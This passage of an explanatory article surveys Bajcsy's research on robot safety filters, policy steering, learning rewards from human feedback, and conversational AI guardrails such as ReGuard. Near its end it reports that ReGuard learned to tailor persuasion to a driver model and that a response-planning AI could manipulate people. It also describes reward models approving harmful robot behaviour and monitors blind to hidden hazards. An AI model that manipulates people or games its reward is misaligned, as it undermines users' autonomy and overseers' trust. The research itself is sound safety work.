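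They ran 60 trials with the candy bag for each method. Without a filter, the arm lifted the bag safely in 38% of trials and spilled in the rest. The abrupt filter prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the arm stalled instead. LatentCBF also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%. But the arm still stalled in 60% of trials from one of the three starting positions, partly because the corrections sometimes led the controller into situations it had not been trained for.

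### What a latent certificate covers

None of these methods proves that the physical robot will stay safe. A filter that keeps the robot from hitting the wall does come with such a proof, or certificate, as long as its model of the robot is right. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee. Even a perfect solution would only ensure that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

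That representation can omit information about the danger. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system whose latent model makes no errors and whose latent signals always indicate safety, while its physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The encoder discards the information needed to detect the failure, so no monitor that relies only on the encoder's output can detect it. The same problem can arise in practice with the pan of wax. If a warm pan and an overheated one look the same to the camera, the filter has to treat them the same.

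They also show when a latent certificate carries over to the physical system. The discarded motion has to die out on its own, as the swinging of a hanging load does. The filter also needs two extra margins, one for errors in the latent model and one for differences in safety between states with the same latent encoding.

A filter with hand-written constraints could have a perfect proof about the arm's position and still not prevent the bag from spilling, because its equations do not include spilling. A latent safety filter offers partial protection against hazards like this. The experiments support using one as an extra layer, but its output does not certify that an action is safe.

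Calibration can offer a statistical bound in place of a proof, but it makes a filter more cautious. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze where a planner steered a ball past a block. They set each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions. A filter on the planner's own latent space refused 30% of safe actions, and the ball reached only 39% of its reachable goals, compared with 72% without a filter. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, refused 16% of safe actions, and the ball reached 72% of its goals.

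The planner's latent space had lost information about the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent space classified both scenes the same way in every pair. It met the 2% limit overall but accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 3% for the separate encoder. A filter can therefore meet its overall limit and still miss many hazards of one kind. A separate safety encoder looks like a promising remedy, though the evidence comes from one simulated maze.

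World models can also be wrong about what they do represent. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that reached a slippery patch and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks all made the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement stayed low and the car crashed. In another simulation, an arm carried a globe past a vase. When the researchers disturbed the world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any method, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

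Cao and Bansal propose checking the predictions at every step. Their filter compares the predicted state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. If recent errors are large, it evaluates a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest safety value among them. Bajcsy's confidence parameter works on a similar principle.

The two tested this in 480 runs on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. In familiar conditions, all the filters prevented many of the misses. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many misses as the best older one. But the method reacts only after an error has appeared. It also compares two states that both come through the encoder, so by Mootz and colleagues' argument it cannot detect a hazard that the encoder discards.

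### Rules inferred from the scene

Another approach uses an AI model to write the safety rules. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system for mobile robots. A vision-language model identifies hazards in the camera image and assigns each one a spatial relation (on, near, around or between). For a wet-floor sign, it marks both the sign and the area around it as unsafe. CORE then places that area on a map, and a filter based on the known equations of the robot's motion keeps the robot out. In the paper's tests, CORE prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods without contextual reasoning.

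CORE needs no recordings of failures, and an engineer can read its rules and the reasons for them. It also offers a probabilistic guarantee about the robot's physical position, but only if it detects an unsafe area before the robot enters it. Its rules describe places to avoid, which is its main limitation for Bajcsy's purposes because a candy bag can spill anywhere on the table, depending on how the arm moves it.

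A fair test would run both kinds of filter on the same arm, with some hazards that depend on place and others that depend on movement. The researchers would adjust the filters to refuse the same share of safe actions, then introduce stiffer bags and hidden heat. They would record failures with instruments that neither filter can read, such as a scale for spilled candy and a thermometer in the wax. If the latent filter kept failures near its calibrated rate under those changes, the lack of a physical certificate would matter less in practice. The case for explicit rules would be stronger if the latent filter reported a safe value during many failures and the inferred rules prevented those failures. The rules would also have to prevent spills caused by a bad movement in a permitted place, which a map of forbidden areas cannot do.

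## Making models trained by others safe to use

Anyone with modest computing power can download a robot foundation model, a large controller that someone else has trained on many tasks, and run it on a robot at home or in a business. In the abstract KTH published for her 2026 talk "How to Control a Robot You Didn't Train", Bajcsy warns that whoever does this inherits the model's biases and failure modes along with its abilities, without fully understanding where they came from. This makes it hard to predict whether the robot will behave safely in a new place. She therefore looks for ways to add control when the model is deployed. These methods can act on the model's inputs, such as the wording of an instruction, on its internals, such as the process that generates movements, or on its outputs.

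A safety filter can block a movement that leads to a spill, but it doesn't choose between two safe movements when the user would accept only one. For example, it would let a robot serve a glass of water with its fingers inside the glass, because nothing spills. Policy steering, which changes what a trained controller does without retraining it, handles such cases by choosing among movements that the controller proposes.

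### Choosing among a robot's own plans

Many recent controllers can produce several different movements from the same camera image because they learned from people who did the task in different ways. Such a controller may be able to produce the right movement but do so too rarely. If each proposed movement has a 30% chance of suiting the user, six independent proposals have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of including at least one that does. The difficulty is recognizing a suitable movement before the robot moves.

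Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, used a vision-language model for this. Such a model can work out that a guest doesn't want fingers in the water, but it can't tell from a list of gripper positions where the fingers will end up. Their system, FOREWARN, therefore leaves the prediction to a world model:

1. The controller proposes 100 plans, which the program groups into six.
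2. The world model predicts the outcome of each. Its training data included failed attempts as well as successful ones.
3. The vision-language model turns each prediction into a sentence, for example that the robot takes the cup by its handle. It works directly from the world model's latent states, and the researchers trained it on descriptions they had written by hand.
4. The same model compares the six sentences with the user's instruction and picks a plan.

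The team tested FOREWARN on a real robot arm that picked up a cup, picked up a bag of chips or put a fork in a bowl. They compared it with a classifier trained to label predicted outcomes as successes or failures, and with a vision-language model that described outcomes without a world model. They then changed the instructions, for instance by saying that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the arm had to grasp the rim.

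| Success rate (cup, bag, fork) | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 30%, 20%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 30% |
| No world model | 40%, 20%, 20% | 30%, 50%, 20% |
| Success classifier | 80%, 70%, 70% | 0%, 10%, 20% |
| FOREWARN | 80%, 70%, 70% | 80%, 70%, 60% |

The classifier matched FOREWARN until the instructions changed, but then it kept choosing the grasps it had learned were right for the old instruction. With 20 trials per method, most of these figures have error margins of 13 to 16 percentage points, but the gap between the two methods under new instructions is much larger.

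Each decision takes 3.7 seconds, almost as long as the movement being evaluated, which lasts 64 steps at 15 steps per second. The world model accounts for only 0.1 seconds of the decision time. Wu and colleagues traced most of the failures to imprecise predictions by the world model. FOREWARN also depends on at least one proposal being good, because it picks one even if all six are bad.

### Checking actions against a stated plan

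Some vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, generate a text description of the next step before acting. Even when the description is correct, the robot can make the wrong movement, such as grasping the cream cheese when the described step is to pick up the soup.

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a system called SEAL to catch such mismatches. Each time the controller writes a new step, SEAL samples ten action sequences and simulates each one until the controller is ready to write the next step. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then checks whether the robot has achieved the written step, using images from the start of the task and the end of the sequence. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

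The researchers tested SEAL on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with 50 trials per task. They compared it with an ordinary controller, with the same kind of controller steered by V-GPS, an earlier method that scores short stretches of movement, and with a controller that writes plans but has no checks. These are the results after training on their largest dataset:

| Average success rate | Ordinary | V-GPS | Written plans | SEAL |
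|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations of skills | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |
| Rephrased instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects added or replaced | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |

On new combinations, SEAL helped only when the controller had learned enough to propose something useful. After training on the smallest dataset, the controller succeeded 16% of the time with SEAL and 18% without it.

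Going from one candidate to ten raised the average computing time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. Some steps took much longer because GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds to answer each query. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, and it did worse when one object hid another.

These results probably overstate how well SEAL would work on a real robot. The team tested SEAL in a simulator and used copies of that simulator to predict outcomes, so the predictions were about as accurate as possible. A real robot would need a world model or a detailed digital replica of the room, and prediction errors were already the main cause of FOREWARN's failures. SEAL also has no images from the middle of a movement, so it can miss a collision that leaves no visible trace at the end. It checks only whether the robot follows the plan it wrote, so it would approve a harmful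 plan that the robot carries out accurately.

### Learning preferences from few comparisons

A written instruction is enough if the user can put a preference into words. Otherwise the robot has to learn it from feedback, which is slow to collect on real hardware. Bajcsy and her co-authors took about a day to collect 200 rankings of robot behavior for one task.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a program called a reward model to score behavior in a way that reproduces people's rankings. A reward model that works from camera images has to learn both what to look at and how to score it. Bobu, Peng and colleagues had argued in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (2023) that a robot's representation of a task should reflect what people care about, and Bajcsy had shown in her work on misspecification what can go wrong when it doesn't.

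In RAPL, a method from Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, all the feedback goes into learning what to look at. The person ranks three videos of the task. An image encoder then learns to place two videos close together if the person would consider them similar. With A as the reference video and d as the distance between two videos, the model of the person's judgment is

P(B is more like A than C is) = e^(−d(A,B)) / (e^(−d(A,B)) + e^(−d(A,C)))

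If B is at distance 1 from A and C is at distance 2, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the encoder to make the person's actual rankings as probable as possible.

RAPL then computes the reward without further rankings. It uses a technique called optimal transport to match the frames of the robot's video to those of a video the person liked, so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The reward is higher when this distance is smaller.

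The 2023 experiments used a simulated person whose true preferences the researchers knew. In a simple simulation where a robot had to push an object without entering a forbidden zone, training with RAPL's reward worked as well as training with the true reward. In a task where the robot had to push two objects together, RAPL did better than ordinary reward learning from the same 150 ranked triplets.

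Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, applied the method to a real robot arm, again with a cup, a bag of chips and a fork. They built the reward from 20 human rankings and used it to rank many more of the robot's movements automatically. They then fine-tuned the controller on these artificial rankings. This took a fifth as much human feedback as before. The arm, which had often squeezed the bag in the middle, learned to lift it by the edges. Unlike steering, fine-tuning requires access to the controller itself. The artificial rankings also repeat any mistake the encoder learned from the 20 real ones.

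### Why reward models need bad examples

Reward models for robots tend to be too generous. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three of them on videos from RoboArena, a project in which human evaluators at several sites score real robots. For each pair of attempts at a task, they checked whether the model and the evaluator ranked the same attempt higher. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models' rankings matched the evaluators' 72–77% of the time. On tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, they matched only 52–62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

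In one video, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, and two of the models kept raising its score. In another, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl that the robot had been told not to touch, and all three models gave it a high score. Tian and colleagues blame the training data, because robotics datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations and researchers usually discard the failures. A model trained only on successes can learn to reward progress without learning to lower the score for mistakes.

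They then added examples of failure to the prompt of one model, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 to score the videos. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Descriptions with videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but not on the hardest ones. For those, the model also needed a score for each moment of the failed attempt, which raised accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use. Since people had scored only whole attempts, the researchers had the model produce ten sets of scores and kept one whose totals agreed with the human preference. They tested the model on the same tasks shown in the examples, so it is unclear how much the examples would help with a new task.

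Tian and colleagues argue that a lack of information about force, touch or sound does not explain the models' errors, because people judged the same behavior accurately without it. They also object to estimating the reward model's uncertainty instead of collecting failures, because without examples of bad behavior it is extremely hard to calibrate how often a model approves it. They ask laboratories and companies to release their existing records of failures, and don't think robots necessarily need to cause new accidents to provide these examples.

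### Conversations as control problems

Bajcsy has applied the same ideas to AI systems that have no body. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue that the safety of an AI system's output depends on what people do in response, so it cannot be judged from the output alone. In their example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and the chatbot says to put the kernels in a bowl and the bowl in the microwave. Each instruction looks harmless, but the child may choose a metal bowl. A safer chatbot would specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start, much as a car brakes before a crash becomes unavoidable.

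They distinguish a person's values from their needs. Values are preferences that the AI should satisfy as well as it can, while needs are limits that it must never cross, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. Safety means that the person's critical needs stay satisfied at all times. The corresponding calculation extends the one for a robot and a wall:

V(z) = max over AI strategies of [ min over human responses of [ min over t of ℓ(z(t)) ] ]

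Here z is the AI's internal representation of the conversation and ℓ is the safety margin. The new term is the minimum over human responses, which makes the calculation a game against an imaginary user who does the worst thing the designer considers possible. Suppose the margin is −1 if metal goes into the microwave and 1 otherwise. Telling the child to use "a bowl" has a worst case of −1, while telling the child to use "a microwave-safe bowl" has a worst case of 1 only if the designer assumes the child will follow the advice.

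A safety filter could then override a chatbot's answers the way it overrides a robot's movements. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that such a filter keeps the conversation from reaching a failure if its predictions are accurate and the person acts within the assumed limits. But as with a latent safety filter, the proof covers only harm that the AI recognizes.

### Recovery instead of refusal

Most guardrails for language models block outputs they classify as unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that doing nothing can also be dangerous, for instance when the model is steering a car toward an obstacle. Bajcsy and Fisac jointly supervised this work. The team's guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model trained by trial and error in simulation. It learns which actions will lead to failure and what to do instead. The same guardrail can protect different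 AI models without access to their internals.

In the first test, a language model steered a simulated car around obstacles using a written description of the scene. When ReGuard chose the actions, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller that knew the car's exact position. A version trained on another language model's ratings of each action, instead of the actual outcome, succeeded in 44.4%. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task and ran with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%, and GPT-4o in 31.7%. Newer general models might do better.

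ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its recovery failed. It still raised the success rate of every driving model the team protected with it. A conventional guardrail that stopped the simulation when it detected danger had fewer crashes but did not help more cars reach the goal, and stopping the simulation is not an option for a real car at speed.

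In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, a good general model. The small model the team built ReGuard from succeeded from five. With only eight carts, these results are weak evidence.

In the last test, another language model played the driver, and ReGuard could only give advice. The researchers told ReGuard which way the car should turn, so its task was to persuade the driver. When ReGuard gave advice only in dangerous situations, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that responded only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the recommended action in capital letters.

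### Harm that is hard to measure

The main objection to this program is that harm in a conversation is much harder to define and predict than a crash. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge the difference. A car can detect a collision, but a chatbot that makes a subtly racist remark may have no way to observe how it affects the reader. They propose four sources for a definition of harm:

- Society and designers can set explicit rules for everyone.
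- AI models can draw on common sense learned from their training data. When shown the popcorn conversation, GPT-4 identified the risk of an unsuitable bowl, though the authors call such evidence anecdotal.
- Users can state their own needs, such as a severe allergy.
- An AI system can infer unstated needs from someone's behavior, for example that a topic distresses them.

To predict how people will respond to a chatbot, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to simulate many possible responses and guarding against all plausible ones. But as with the drone in a small room, guarding against every conceivable response could leave the chatbot little to say. They call choosing the right degree of pessimism an open challenge. They also expect safety assurances to be only statistical for the foreseeable future, so very rare disasters would remain possible.

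The ReGuard experiments do not settle the objection, because the researchers chose failures that a computer can measure by distance to an obstacle or dollars over budget. Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks for AI agents lack simulators with such reliable signals. Their guardrail also enforces one fixed definition of safety, so it cannot yet adapt to a particular user's needs.

Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a system that plans how people will respond could also manipulate them. They argue that a filter is harder to exploit this way if it guards against all plausible responses without estimating which is most likely. They also say the safety mechanism must be secure against tampering, which will require standards and regulatory oversight. The advice in capital letters was meant to prevent a crash, but it shows that training on outcomes can teach a model to tailor its persuasion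 to the listener.

In their project for Schmidt Sciences, Bajcsy and Aditi Raghunathan will test the safety of AI systems through adversarial games with several players. Unlike a fixed list of test questions, an opponent in a game can change its approach after each answer the AI system gives.
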